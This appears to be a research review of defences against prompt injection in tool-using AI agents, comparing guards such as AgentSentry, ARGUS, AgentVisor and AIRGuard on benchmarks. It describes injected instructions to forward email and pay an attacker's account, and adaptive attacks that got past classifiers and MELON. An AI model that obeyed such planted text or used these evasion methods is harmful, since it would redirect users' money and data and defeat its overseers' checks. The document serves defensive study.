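| 4 | The user's request | Cleaned |

In the probe, the model checks whether the tool result contains text meant to direct the agent. If it does, the model quotes those passages and states what action they would lead to. Ordinary software then deletes the passages to make the cleaned version.

Let pᵢ(x) be the share of runs under replay i that propose exactly action x. Let a be the call the agent wants to make, and b the action that the probe exposed. The two main scores are

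S_L = p₁(a) − p₄(a) and S_M = p₂(b) − p₃(b).

AgentSentry raises an alarm if S_L and S_M are both above zero. A positive S_L means the agent stops proposing the call once the suspect passages are gone, even though it still has the user's request. A positive S_M means those passages also account for the action the probe exposed. Two further rules check for a gradual shift over three tool results and for exposed actions that the agent proposes later.

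In one test, the user asks the agent to schedule a lunch. The description of a calendar event contains instructions to forward the user's unread email to an attacker and delete the sent message. The agent first looks up a contact and creates the event. It still proposes both calls when AgentSentry removes the instructions from the context, so AgentSentry allows them even though the probe has already exposed the hidden instructions. The agent then proposes to read the unread email. AgentSentry raises the alarm because the agent no longer proposes that call once the instructions are removed.

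After an alarm, the agent continues from the cleaned text. In 560 attacked workspace cases, this raised utility to 92.3%, from 55.4% when an alarm ended the run.

*AgentSentry* reports no successful attacks in 949 AgentDojo cases with each of three models. The 95% confidence interval for each model's attack success rate is therefore 0% to 0.39%. Utility under attack averaged 76.1%, and AgentSentry wrongly intervened in 2.06% to 5.15% of clean runs, depending on the model.

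The researchers also built 96 longer attacked workflows, in which hostile text took effect after a delay, stayed in the agent's memory or came in pieces from several sources. Eleven of the attacks succeeded against AgentSentry, which also intervened in 9 of 96 matching harmless workflows. Its perfect score on AgentDojo therefore seems to depend partly on how short those tasks are.

The probe looks for text that tries to control the agent, and its instructions exempt ordinary factual claims. A false account number for Alice could therefore stay in the cleaned email, and the agent would still attempt the payment. *AgentSentry* acknowledges that its replays can't determine whether a plausible value is true, a gap that adaptive attackers can use.

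### Comparing results and costs

*AgentSentry* also tested the other three methods on the same tasks. These figures are averages over GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3-Max, and those in the attack columns are also averaged over three types of static attack.

| Guard | Attack success | Utility under attack | Utility without attack | Clean runs with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 49.4% | 78.7% | 0% |
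| MELON | 1.5% | 33.0% | 66.3% | 17.5% |
| CausalArmor | 12.4% | 52.5% | 69.4% | 56.4% |
| AttriGuard | 4.3% | 71.6% | 73.5% | 23.4% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 76.1% | 77.3% | 3.8% |

MELON stops most attacks but often prevents the agent from finishing the user's task. CausalArmor intervenes in more than half of clean runs, but it does this by rewriting text and trying again, so these interventions are not equivalent to false blocks.

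CausalArmor's attack success rate of 12.4% is far above the rates in Kim and colleagues' own tests, which were mostly below 1%. Ahad and colleagues found no released code for the part of CausalArmor they wanted to study, so they rebuilt it from the paper, and 3.4% of attacks succeeded against their version. The three studies used different models and attacks, and researchers may tune their own system more carefully than a rival's. Researchers who didn't build AgentSentry still need to confirm its lead over the others.

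The methods also differ in how much extra model work they require:

| Guard | Extra model work | Running time compared with no guard |
|---|---|---|
| MELON | One masked run per step | 2.2–2.3 times in clean runs (Kim and colleagues) |
| CausalArmor | For each privileged call, a small model scores n + 2 versions of the context, where n is the number of tool results; after a flag, a model rewrites the text and the agent runs again | 1.2–1.3 times in clean runs, 1.4–2.0 times under attack (Kim and colleagues) |
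| AttriGuard | One replay per step that proposes a call, rewriting of each new tool result, and sometimes a judge | 2.8–2.9 times under attack (He and colleagues) |
| AgentSentry | Up to three replays besides the agent's own run | 2.2 times in clean runs, 1.9 times under attack (*AgentSentry*) |

CausalArmor needs the least computation when nobody is attacking, because a small model can score all the versions in one batch and the compute-heavy rewriting happens only after a flag. AgentSentry has four conditions but can need fewer than four extra replays, because the agent's own proposal can serve as the first, and the last two would repeat the first two if the probe finds nothing to remove. In clean runs, the average number of model calls rose from 4.49 to 8.04.

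### Testing whether private data influenced an argument

A similar experiment can show whether an agent used a private fact without stating it. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models an invented customer's age, gender, income and occupation and asked them to prepare a product offer. In most sessions, a memo in the context claimed that the offer had to include these details. In 90 sessions, the instructions also restricted the use of the details, but in 40 of those the models still copied at least one detail into the tool call.

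A guard can find copied values by searching a tool call's arguments. But a model could also use income without mentioning it, for example by offering a "luxury" product because the customer is rich. To test for this, the researchers set the income to $75,000, $175,000 or $275,000 and kept everything else the same, including a rule against using income. They tested each income five times with every combination of two DeepSeek models and two versions of the memo, making 60 calls in total.

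No statistical test showed an effect of income on the calls (the smallest p-value was 0.118), and the models chose the standard product tier in all 60 calls. The calls differed in 58 of 60 comparisons between incomes, but they also differed in all 120 comparisons between repeats with the same income, mostly in wording and in a field for review status.

Dong and colleagues then checked that their test could detect influence when it existed by allowing the models to choose a standard, premium or luxury tier according to income. The models chose the correct tier in all 30 calls, and the test detected the link to income (p = 0.001). This makes the negative result credible, but that result covers only two models and one kind of offer.

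For the email to Alice, a tester could replace the clinic visit with a plumber's visit in the same time slot, generate several emails for each version and compare them. Deleting the appointment wouldn't work, because that would free up Thursday morning and the email should change anyway. The tester would also have to decide in advance what to compare, such as whether the email hints at the user's health.

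This test needs many repeats to separate the effect of the changed context from ordinary variation. Dong and colleagues used 15 calls for each model and memo. Making that many calls is practical when testing an agent before release, but slow for a guard that has to judge every email.

### The same payment from a different source

In August 2026, Ahad and colleagues tested whether influence measures can distinguish a legitimate lookup from an attack. They built 24 cases, six each for sending money, sending an email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to Slack. In one version of the payment, the user types Alice's account number, and in another, a legitimate tool returns it. The user's permission, the call and its intended effect are the same in both. They also made an unauthorised version of each call, such as a payment to Mallory instead of Alice.

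They scored these calls with their reconstruction of CausalArmor's margin, using two models to calculate the probabilities. A lower score means outside text supports the call more, relative to how much the user's request supports it, which CausalArmor treats as a sign of attack.

| Result | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised calls that looked more like an attack when the value came from a tool | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
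| Average change in score from moving the value to a tool | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| Average change in score from making the call unauthorised | −0.53 | −0.46 |
| Cases where an authorised call went from allowed to flagged at τ = 0 | 20 of 24 | 18 of 24 |

The score measured influence correctly. Nearly all of the first change came from the value that had moved (99.7% with Llama and 96.4% with Gemma). Unauthorised calls also looked more like attacks on average, so the score contains some information about authorisation. But moving a value to a legitimate tool changed the score about twice as much as making the call unauthorised. The harmless change was larger in 23 of 24 individual cases with Llama, but in only 14 with Gemma.

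Ahad and colleagues then tried every possible threshold, and none cleanly separated authorised calls from unauthorised ones. At τ = 0, the guard flagged 62.5% of authorised calls and 75.0% of unauthorised ones with Llama. With Gemma, it flagged 72.9% of authorised calls and 91.7% of unauthorised ones. A threshold that flagged no authorised calls caught only 12 of 48 unauthorised calls with Llama and 18 of 48 with Gemma.

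The same pattern appears in ordinary benchmark tasks. Across 29 privileged decisions, the user's text was the strongest influence in 75.0% of cases where the user had stated the necessary value, but in 16.7% of cases where the agent had to look it up. In another 26 harmless decisions, the reconstructed guard started rewriting text in 18. This took about 2.4 seconds on average, but the researchers didn't establish whether it made any tasks fail.

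### How two complete guards handled the cases

The guard AgentWatcher finds the text that most influenced a call, then has a language model check that text against written rules. When the outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of 24 authorised calls and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones. When the outside text contained a conflicting instruction, it flagged all 24 calls of each kind. If a stranger's email told Alice's agent to pay someone else, AgentWatcher might therefore stop the payment Alice requested as well as the stranger's.

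In a separate test on 200 inputs, AgentWatcher reduced attack success from 16% to 0% but also lowered utility from 60% to 28%. When AgentWatcher flags a call, the software cancels it and deletes the earlier tool results, which may explain some of the lost utility.

AttriGuard judges a call only if its arguments differ from those in the replay. Ahad and colleagues tested each kind of call 240 times:

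| Outcome | Authorised calls | Unauthorised calls |
|---|---|---|
| Passed automatically because the replay made the same call | 70 | 138 |
| Went to the judge | 169 | 101 |
| Blocked by the judge | 112 | 86 |
| Blocked in total | 113 | 87 |

The judge blocked 85% of the unauthorised calls it received and 66% of the authorised ones. But 57.5% of unauthorised calls never reached it. In those cases, the replay proposed exactly the same call even with the outside text weakened. The audit doesn't establish whether the hostile instruction caused this.

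In total, AttriGuard blocked 36.3% of unauthorised calls and 47.1% of authorised ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference (unauthorised minus authorised) runs from -36.3 to +14.6 percentage points. AttriGuard therefore showed no clear advantage in blocking unauthorised calls on these cases, but the difference is too uncertain to conclude that it blocks them less often than authorised ones.

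### What happened when the agent kept working

AttriGuard did better in a live test, where the agent continued after each verdict. Ahad and colleagues ran 14 benchmark tasks with three kinds of outside text, both with and without AttriGuard. They repeated each combination five times, so each entry in the table covers 70 runs.

| Outside text | Unauthorised outcomes: without → with AttriGuard | Authorised outcomes preserved: without → with AttriGuard |
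|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 → 0 | 41 → 35 |
| Agrees with the user | 0 → 0 | 60 → 52 |
| Conflicts with the user | 17 → 2 | 38 → 47 |

With conflicting text, AttriGuard reduced unauthorised outcomes from 24.3% to 2.9%. The researchers had predicted that authorised outcomes would fall most in this condition, but they rose from 54.3% to 67.1%. With only 14 tasks, the rise could be due to chance. Authorised outcomes fell in the other two conditions, which suggests that AttriGuard prevents some of them when there is no conflict.

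The results depended largely on what the agent did after a block. With conflicting text, AttriGuard blocked 13 proposals for the unauthorised action, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user had authorised. It also blocked nine authorised proposals, and the agent did not recover from any of those blocks.

The researchers also found a flaw in the version of AttriGuard they tested. If its intervention left the agent with only empty tool results, the next set of calls could run without a check. This happened to 18 of 168 privileged calls, two of which produced the unauthorised outcome. The flaw is specific to that version, and correcting one part of the code restored the check.

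In 13 of the 420 runs, the benchmark's utility score counted the task as successful even though the agent hadn't preserved the effect the user authorised.

### What the audit refutes

The audit shows that a call can be authorised even when outside text influences it more than the user's request does. The payment to Alice is the same whether the user types her account number or the agent looks it up, but the score changed in the same direction in every case and with both models.

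Influence may still be useful evidence, since unauthorised calls looked worse on average and AttriGuard prevented most of the unauthorised outcomes in the live test. The result also agrees in part with what the guards' designers wrote. He and colleagues had already named delegation to outside content as a limit of their method.

The audit's percentages are also poor estimates of how often guards fail in everyday use. Ahad and colleagues constructed all 24 cases so that a single value could change its source, and supplied the unauthorised calls instead of waiting for an agent to propose them. The live test used one fixed conflicting instruction. The findings about CausalArmor come from a reconstruction, and the audit didn't test MELON or AgentSentry.

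Those two guards should be less likely to flag Alice's genuine email as an attack, because they detect text that directs the agent, and an account number alone doesn't do that. For the same reason, they would probably fail to flag the false number. CausalArmor would tend to flag whichever email supplied the number, since Alice's real number and the attacker's false one affect the payment in the same way.

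## Combining the checks and acting on the verdict

No single check reliably stops both harmful calls in Alice's case, so a guard needs several checks and a rule for combining their results into one verdict.

### Three ways to combine checks

The strictest rule is that every check must pass. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue for it in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*. They propose four checks: whether the source of a command may give it, whether the agent's overall objective is authorised, whether this action serves that objective, and whether information stays within its permitted boundaries. A guard that leaves out one check can approve a call that fails it but passes the other three. For example, an agent that deletes a production database to free up storage is working for the right person on the right objective, but the objective doesn't authorise that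 action.

A second approach is to run a fast check on every call and a slower check only on the calls that the first one flags. In Shavit's system, a model writes a plan before the agent reads anything, and ordinary code compares each call with the plan in about six millionths of a second. A reasoning model then reviews each flagged call in about 3.6 seconds and can clear it.

A guard can also combine the results into one weighted score and block calls that score below a threshold, but good results can then outweigh a bad one. Suppose the payment to the attacker's account scores 1 for serving the goal, 1 for using a permitted tool and 0.1 for provenance. With equal weights, the score is 0.7, so the payment passes a threshold of 0.6, although it would fail if every check had to pass.

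Shavit's attempt to combine a plan check with a detector of unusual behaviour had mixed results. The plan check alone caught 76.2% of hijacked calls at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The detector alone caught 7.2%, and adding the plan check's score raised this only to 12.1%. When a different person took over the session, adding the score made the detector worse, because the new person's requests produced a new plan and their calls fitted that plan.

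### What three imperfect checks achieve

Suppose a guard has three checks, and each misses 10% of attacks and wrongly blocks 5% of good calls. If a call must pass all three and their errors are independent, the guard misses 0.1³ = 0.1% of attacks, because all three checks have to miss the same attack, but it blocks 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% of good calls, because any one check can block a call.

The other rules give different results with the same checks. In this table, the score weights the checks equally and blocks a call when at least two flag it. Under escalation, each check after the first reviews only the calls that the previous one flagged, and can clear them.

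| Rule | Attacks let through, independent errors | Good calls blocked, independent errors | Attacks let through, identical errors | Good calls blocked, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every check must pass | 0.1% | 14.3% | 10% | 5% |
| Equal-weight score | 2.8% | 0.7% | 10% | 5% |
| Escalation | 27.1% | 0.01% | 10% | 5% |

If all three checks err on the same calls, the guard does no better than one check, whichever rule it uses.

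False blocks also add up over a task. Alice's request needs four calls, so if errors are independent, the strictest rule would wrongly block at least one call in about 46% of clean runs.

Shavit's replays of recorded runs show a similar trade-off. A list of permitted tools let 10.2% of attacks succeed and flagged 16.2% of legitimate tasks. Adding conditions on the arguments lowered the share of successful attacks to 5.5% but raised the share of legitimate tasks flagged to 32.9%. Requiring the calls to follow a planned order brought these figures to 3.3% and 40.4%.

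Escalation can let through fewer attacks than the table suggests if a developer makes the reviewer stricter about clearing flagged calls. In one version of Shavit's system, the reviewer reduced the share of legitimate tasks with a flagged call from 27.6% to 21.1% without clearing any of 226 flagged harmful calls. Anthropic's two-stage classifier cleared far more flagged calls, which nearly eliminated false blocks but also let through more dangerous actions.

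### Why checks tend to fail together

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The answer depends on how strongly the layers' errors are correlated. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two checks that judge the same input. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, and their misses have correlation ρ, then

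P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two checks each miss 10% of bad tool calls, both miss the same call 1% of the time when the correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce forbidden content, and found that they did not fail independently.

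Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often guards on agent actions miss the same ones. The guards were a layer of 174 fixed text patterns and four language models acting as judges, and the test included 560 actions that a guard should block. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43. The text patterns missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the patterns and one of those judges, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

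Using models from different companies helped little. A DeepSeek judge's misses overlapped with those of the Anthropic and OpenAI judges about as much as the Anthropic judges' misses overlapped with one another.

One reason for such overlap is that some cases are hard for any model. Yang attributes 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to difficulty, depending on the measure of difficulty used. Models can also share weaknesses. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) points out that model-based checkers often fail for the same reasons as the models they check, so a series of them can't correct an error they all make.

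Checks that share a context can also fail together. Suppose one model checks Alice's payment with three prompts that all include the attacker's email. If the model treats the email as genuine, it will probably conclude that the payment serves the goal, the account number has a source and the recipient is Alice. A mail program that authenticates the sender doesn't rely on the model's reading of the email, so it is less likely to make the same mistake.

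A check can be weak even if it fails independently of the others. On cases about cloud services and software infrastructure, Yang's text patterns missed 52.9% of the actions they should have blocked. Adding patterns for cloud services reduced the pattern layer's overall misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that a set of three judges had missed. The test also didn't include an attacker who adapted to the guards, and someone who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them.

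### ARGUS: checking the evidence behind a call

Weng and colleagues combine several of these checks in ARGUS, which they introduced in May 2026. It tests whether trustworthy evidence supports a call and whether the call stays within the user's request. A run proceeds as follows:

1. ARGUS starts an influence-provenance graph, which records what the agent had read before each action. At first it contains only the system prompt and the user's request, both labelled benign. A model also derives three invariants from the request, which are limits that nothing the agent reads later may change.
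2. When the agent reads something, ARGUS adds the call and its result to the graph. Arrows run from the texts already in the agent's context to the call, and from the call to the result. ARGUS doesn't audit calls that only read.
3. A model divides each result into spans of text and labels each one benign or anomalous. An instruction unrelated to the task is anomalous. If the model is unsure, it looks back through the graph for support. For example, a charge that a bill justifies by "compliance policy" is anomalous unless the agent has already retrieved a policy that supports it.
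4. When the agent proposes a call that changes something, a model traces each argument to the spans that support it. The value can be a calculation, such as a January charge plus a late fee. ARGUS treats an argument with no support as if it came from an anomalous span.
5. If any argument relies on an anomalous span, another check determines whether the benign spans alone would support the same value.
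6. A final check compares the whole call with the invariants.
7. ARGUS releases the call if it passes the checks in steps 5 and 6. Otherwise it blocks the call and gives the agent a short hint.

The agent can still read anomalous spans, but ARGUS doesn't accept them as evidence for an action. In early experiments, deleting the spans made the agent complete fewer tasks, since many were harmless.

For Alice's request, the invariants might be to pay only Alice, to pay her 80 euros once, and to tell her when the user is free. These would stop a second payment, but they would keep the clinic out of the email only if the model interpreted the third invariant strictly, because the calendar is benign evidence for the appointment.

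The labelling model might flag the false account number because the two emails conflict, or it might label both numbers benign because the agent found them while carrying out the user's request. Weng and colleagues describe a case in which ARGUS allowed a payment when the only evidence of where to send it was a forged invoice.

### Results on AgentLure

Weng and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentLure, for requests whose details the agent must find in emails, bills or other material. It has ten tasks each for banking, travel, office work and Slack. The researchers combined each task with eight kinds of attack, making 320 attacked cases. Some attacks change an argument or invent a condition, while others are hidden in the agent's memory, an installed skill or a message from another agent. Four people who use agents for more than 20 hours a week wrote the cases.

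Both the agent and ARGUS used GPT-4o-mini. These results compare ARGUS with three alternatives. InjecGuard is an injection classifier, and DRIFT checks tool calls against a plan made from the user's request.

| Guard | Attack success | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Tokens compared with no guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | 38.4% | 1.00× |
| InjecGuard | 12.8% | 90.0% | 28.1% | 1.56× |
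| DRIFT | 8.1% | 80.0% | 35.0% | 2.88× |
| MELON | 1.6% | 65.0% | 10.9% | 1.27× |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 34.1% | 1.24× |

ARGUS best balances stopping attacks with completing tasks here. MELON stopped more attacks, but the agent completed far fewer tasks with it. There were only 40 clean tasks, and the results with ARGUS and with no guard differed by two tasks. Stopping attacks didn't help the agent finish the user's task, since it completed slightly fewer attacked tasks with ARGUS than without it. When attackers knew how ARGUS worked, their success rate rose to 5.9%.

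The researchers also removed one component at a time:

| Version | Attack success | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% |
| Without labelling of spans | 25.0% | 95.0% |
| Without tracing of arguments | 7.5% | 85.0% |
| Without the benign-evidence test | 11.2% | 90.0% |
| Without invariants | 8.1% | 85.0% |

In the last version, ARGUS compared calls directly with the user's request instead of with invariants.

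Without labelling, ARGUS is only slightly safer than no guard, because the later checks depend on the labels. If the model wrongly labels a false statement as benign, the argument appears well supported, and ARGUS skips the benign-evidence test. Only the invariants can then stop the call. The checks' errors are therefore not independent, so multiplying their miss rates would make ARGUS look much safer than it is.

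The result for the benign-evidence test is harder to explain. Weng and colleagues added the test to reduce false blocks by clearing calls that also have good evidence. Removing it should therefore make ARGUS stricter, but more attacks succeeded without it.

### AgentVisor: a separate model with less to read

Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, use a separate model as the guard and limit what it reads. Their system, which they published in April, a month before ARGUS, gives the guard the system prompt, the user's request, the proposed call and a short structured history of earlier calls. The history includes brief summaries of tool results but not the original text. The guard applies three checks in order, and the call must pass all of them:

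1. **Suitability:** is this tool appropriate for the assistant's role under the system prompt?
2. **Taint:** does the call serve the user's request or a legitimate step towards it? Despite its name, this check judges the goal and doesn't use provenance labels.
3. **Integrity:** do the arguments match the people, targets and limits in the request or the history?

The order affects cost and the reason the agent receives, but not whether the call passes, since a later check can't overturn a failure.

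AgentVisor reduced attack success to 0.65% overall. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the guard, the success rate of the strongest attack fell from 45.14% to 0.69%. Utility under that attack rose from 57.74% to 63.75%, and utility without an attack stayed at 85.0%. Runs without an attack took about 1.4 times as long with AgentVisor.

Removing the checks one at a time shows that they catch different attacks. Direct injections, which put the hostile instruction in the user's own message, succeeded 38.95% of the time without the suitability check. Indirect injections succeeded 13.33% of the time without the taint check and 8.89% of the time without the integrity check.

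For Alice's payment, the integrity check has to compare an account number with a request that doesn't contain one. If the summary of the inbox omits both numbers, the guard has no evidence for either. If the summary presents the attacker's number as Alice's, the check could accept that number.

### AIRGuard: evidence is not permission

Like Ameur and colleagues, Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *AIRGuard*, distinguish good evidence for an argument from permission to act on it. Their guard translates each call into a standard description of the kind of action, its target, its expected effect and the source that most influenced it. It then makes these checks:

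- **Authority:** has the user or a trusted policy granted this kind of action, for this target and at this time? The permission can become narrower during the run but never wider.
- **Target and source:** how far does the guard trust the place the action affects and the material that suggested it?
- **Effect:** is the likely effect necessary for the task, or does it resemble a known attack?

The guard also records earlier steps so that it can detect dangerous sequences, such as reading a password and then contacting an outside server.

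AIRGuard has seven possible verdicts: allow, allow and log, ask the user, inspect, run in a sandbox, quarantine and block. Its risk estimate can make a verdict stricter, but it can't authorise an action that the user or policy doesn't permit. In a weighted score, a low risk estimate could make up for missing permission.

The user's request authorises paying Alice but doesn't identify her account. An email can suggest an account number but can't authorise a payment to it, so AIRGuard should escalate both the real payment and the false one.

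Qin and colleagues compared AIRGuard with ARGUS and MELON on two benchmarks. DTAP-150 has 150 tasks in fields such as finance and law. AgentTrap has 141 cases, including attacks hidden in skills and helper scripts. Each cell gives attack success, then utility on harmless tasks:

| Guard | DTAP-150, Sonnet 4.6 | DTAP-150, GPT-5.4-mini | AgentTrap, Sonnet 4.6 | AgentTrap, GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
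| None | 7.0% / 90.0% | 22.0% / 86.0% | 36.3% / 88.0% | 13.2% / 94.0% |
| ARGUS | 1.0% / 56.0% | 7.0% / 60.0% | 5.5% / 88.0% | 22.0% / 91.5% |
| MELON | 7.0% / 42.0% | 5.0% / 52.0% | 25.3% / 92.0% | 18.7% / 96.0% |
| AIRGuard | 1.0% / 72.0% | 4.0% / 75.0% | 5.5% / 84.0% | 8.8% / 90.0% |

ARGUS did much worse here than on AgentLure. It sharply reduced utility on DTAP-150, and with GPT-5.4-mini on AgentTrap, attacks succeeded more often with ARGUS than with no guard. These results show that ARGUS's balance of security and utility on AgentLure may not carry over to other settings. They don't establish its general performance, because the tasks differ from those it was designed for and rivals ran the test.

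AIRGuard also blocked legitimate work. In one AgentTrap case, the agent was updating a presentation with a helper script that would have added a hidden note. AIRGuard stopped the script because the agent had permission to read, write and reply but not to run programs. This prevented the attack, but the agent reported that it couldn't finish the task.

Enforcement accounts for most of AIRGuard's effect. Putting its policy in GPT-5.4-mini's prompt without enforcing it reduced attack success on DTAP-150 from 22% to 17% and left utility at 86%. With enforcement, attack success fell to 4% and utility to 75%.

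### What happens after a block

A guard that stops a bad call still has to decide whether the agent should continue. Ending the run is simple, but the user's task then fails even if the agent could have completed it safely. In one of Ying and colleagues' tests with indirect injections, agents completed 13.33% of attacked tasks when the guard only blocked calls and 66.67% when it explained the problem and let them try once more.

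AgentVisor's explanation gives the failed check and the reason it failed, lists what the agent must avoid, and repeats the user's legitimate goal. Allowing a second correction raised utility under indirect attack only from 73.21% to 74.50% but increased total running time by 45%, so one correction seems to be enough in most cases.

However, AgentVisor runs the corrected call without checking it again. If the agent still has the attacker's email in its context, it could propose another harmful call, and nothing would stop it. ARGUS audits the new proposal the same way as the old one, which adds the overhead of another check.

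A retry helps most when the agent has another source to consult. After blocking a payment, ARGUS might tell the agent to verify the payee. Alice's agent could then look for an earlier email from her and use the real number. In Ahad and colleagues' live test of AttriGuard, agents usually recovered after the guard blocked an unauthorised action but never after it blocked an authorised one, so a retry may do little to correct the guard's mistakes. Weng and colleagues also warn that a detailed hint could help an attacker improve the next attempt.

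Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *From Denial to Detour*, found that hints meant to help agents recover from errors can also lead them to work around a denial. They argue that a denial should apply to the effect of a call, whichever tool the agent uses. If a guard blocks a call that would send the user's money to an attacker's account, it should block every other call that would do the same.

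When retries fail, a guard can hand the decision to a person. The guard in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) first gives the agent corrective feedback. If the retries run out, the guard permanently blocks the call and sends a person the full history of the run.

Researchers have to decide whether referring an action to a human counts as stopping an attack. One judge in Yang's test referred 47 of the 560 actions that a guard should block. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as successes and 9.8% if they didn't. The lower figure is fair only if someone reviews the referrals and decides correctly, but Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

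The request for review should therefore make the decision as easy as possible. It should show both account numbers with the sender and date of each email, and suggest that the user confirm the account number with Alice by phone. A user who sees only "Allow the agent to send 80 euros to Alice?" is more likely to approve the false payment.

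## How the checks hold up against attackers who adapt

Most of the attack success rates so far come from static attacks, which testers write in advance and never change. A real attacker whose first email fails can send another. In an adaptive test, the attacker revises the hostile text using knowledge of the guard, feedback from earlier attempts, or both.

### Why static tests flatter a defence

AgentDojo's standard attack inserts a block of text that claims to come from the user and asks the agent to do another task first. A defence can score well just by recognising that style of text. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with PIGuard, a classifier they used to remove suspicious sentences before the agent read them. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, PIGuard stopped every standard attack, but 28.0% of the attacks succeeded after a language model rewrote them.

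In one case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill. The standard attack adds an instruction to the bill, and PIGuard deletes most of it. An attacker who adapts instead rewrites the bill to name their own account as the payee. Nothing in the rewritten bill reads as an instruction, so PIGuard lets it through and the agent pays the attacker. The false account number in Alice's case would get past PIGuard for the same reason.

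Static attacks also go out of date. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that test sets often consist of attacks that worked on earlier models. Designers may also have used known attacks to build the defence, for example as training data, so testing it on similar attacks is weak evidence of how it handles new ones. In Ma and colleagues' tests, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence in only 0.3% of cases, so every defence they tested with that model looked nearly perfect.

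### What an adaptive test has to specify

An adaptive attacker may know nothing about the guard or may have its complete code and prompts. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model: the attacker can inspect its internal workings, see the probabilities it assigns to its outputs, or see only the outputs. The attacker may learn only whether the attack succeeded, or may also see the guard's verdict, reasons and numerical score.

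The number of tries matters even if the attacker learns nothing from them. Suppose each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^k,

which is 26% for 15 attempts and 64% for 50. A guard with a 2% attack success rate in a single-attempt test could therefore still fail against most persistent attackers.

These choices help explain why two adaptive tests of PIGuard gave very different results. Ma and colleagues' attacker had six rounds of revision, learned only how often each attack succeeded, and reached a 28.0% success rate. Nasr and colleagues' attacker also received the classifier's verdicts and confidence scores, and reached 71%. The tests also differed in other ways, including the search method.

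More feedback doesn't always help the attacker. When Ma and colleagues told their attacking model why each attempt had failed and gave it scores from the PIGuard classifier, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The model concentrated on getting past the classifier and wrote text that was less likely to persuade the agent. More rounds raised the success rate slightly, from 26.0% after two rounds to 30.8% after twelve.

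Nasr and colleagues argue for testing defences against the strongest attacker available, one who knows the full design and has plenty of computing power. They want to find out whether a defence works at all, and they don't consider it secure if a few days of computing can break it. A stranger emailing Alice's friend would usually know less about the design and have less computing power. But if the guard is part of a product anyone can buy, the stranger can open an account and practise there, so it may be unrealistic to assume they get only a few tries.

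### Twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. In all their attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes text, scores the result and uses the scores to write better text. They tried gradient methods, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model rewrites the most promising attacks, and a contest with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the methods they expected to work best.

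| Type of defence | Defences | Result of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that emphasise the user's task or forbid harmful behaviour | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | More than 95% success against each |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign | 96–100% success |
| Classifiers that filter text | Protect AI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor, PIGuard | More than 90% success against the first three, 71% against PIGuard |
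| Hidden tests of the text | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; 76–95% success against MELON |

The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly address jailbreaks and the researchers followed each defence's own test procedure where they could.

Of the 12 defences, only MELON checks proposed tool calls, as the methods in earlier sections do. Meta SecAlign is the specially trained model that sent more unauthorised replies than plain Llama in the paired-email experiment, and Prompt Guard is one of the classifiers from that experiment. None of these defences tracks where an argument came from, compares a call with the user's goal or enforces a policy on tool calls. The results therefore don't show that those checks fail, but they are a good reason to distrust a near-zero attack success rate from a static test.

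MELON runs the agent again with the user's request hidden and flags a call if the agent still makes it. To evade this check, hostile text has to affect the agent in the real run but appear harmless in the masked one. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, an attacker's search found such text in 76% of cases when the attacker didn't know about MELON, and in 95% when the attacker knew the paper and the code. Keeping the masked task secret would therefore provide little protection.

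The human attackers also broke MELON, with 69 successful injections. On a subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human attackers together succeeded in all of them. An automated search that finds no successful attack is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

### A search guided by contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used contextual integrity to guide an adaptive attack on an email assistant. They sampled 150 scenarios in which the user had asked the assistant only to read or summarise emails. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the assistant's system prompt and wrote emails meant to make replying seem appropriate. After each attempt, a judging model recorded which parameter the email had successfully falsified. For example, it noted whether the assistant attributed a claimed permission to the user or to the email's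 sender.

Each scenario had three independent streams, each ending after 15 rounds or once the assistant sent an email. Against an assistant that also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attack succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios. The unrevised emails from the earlier experiment succeeded in 0.67%, or one scenario in 150.

Repeated attempts explain only part of this increase. The attacker's first email, sent before it had any feedback, succeeded in 61.4% of cases, so knowing the assistant's instructions and what to falsify was evidently a large advantage.

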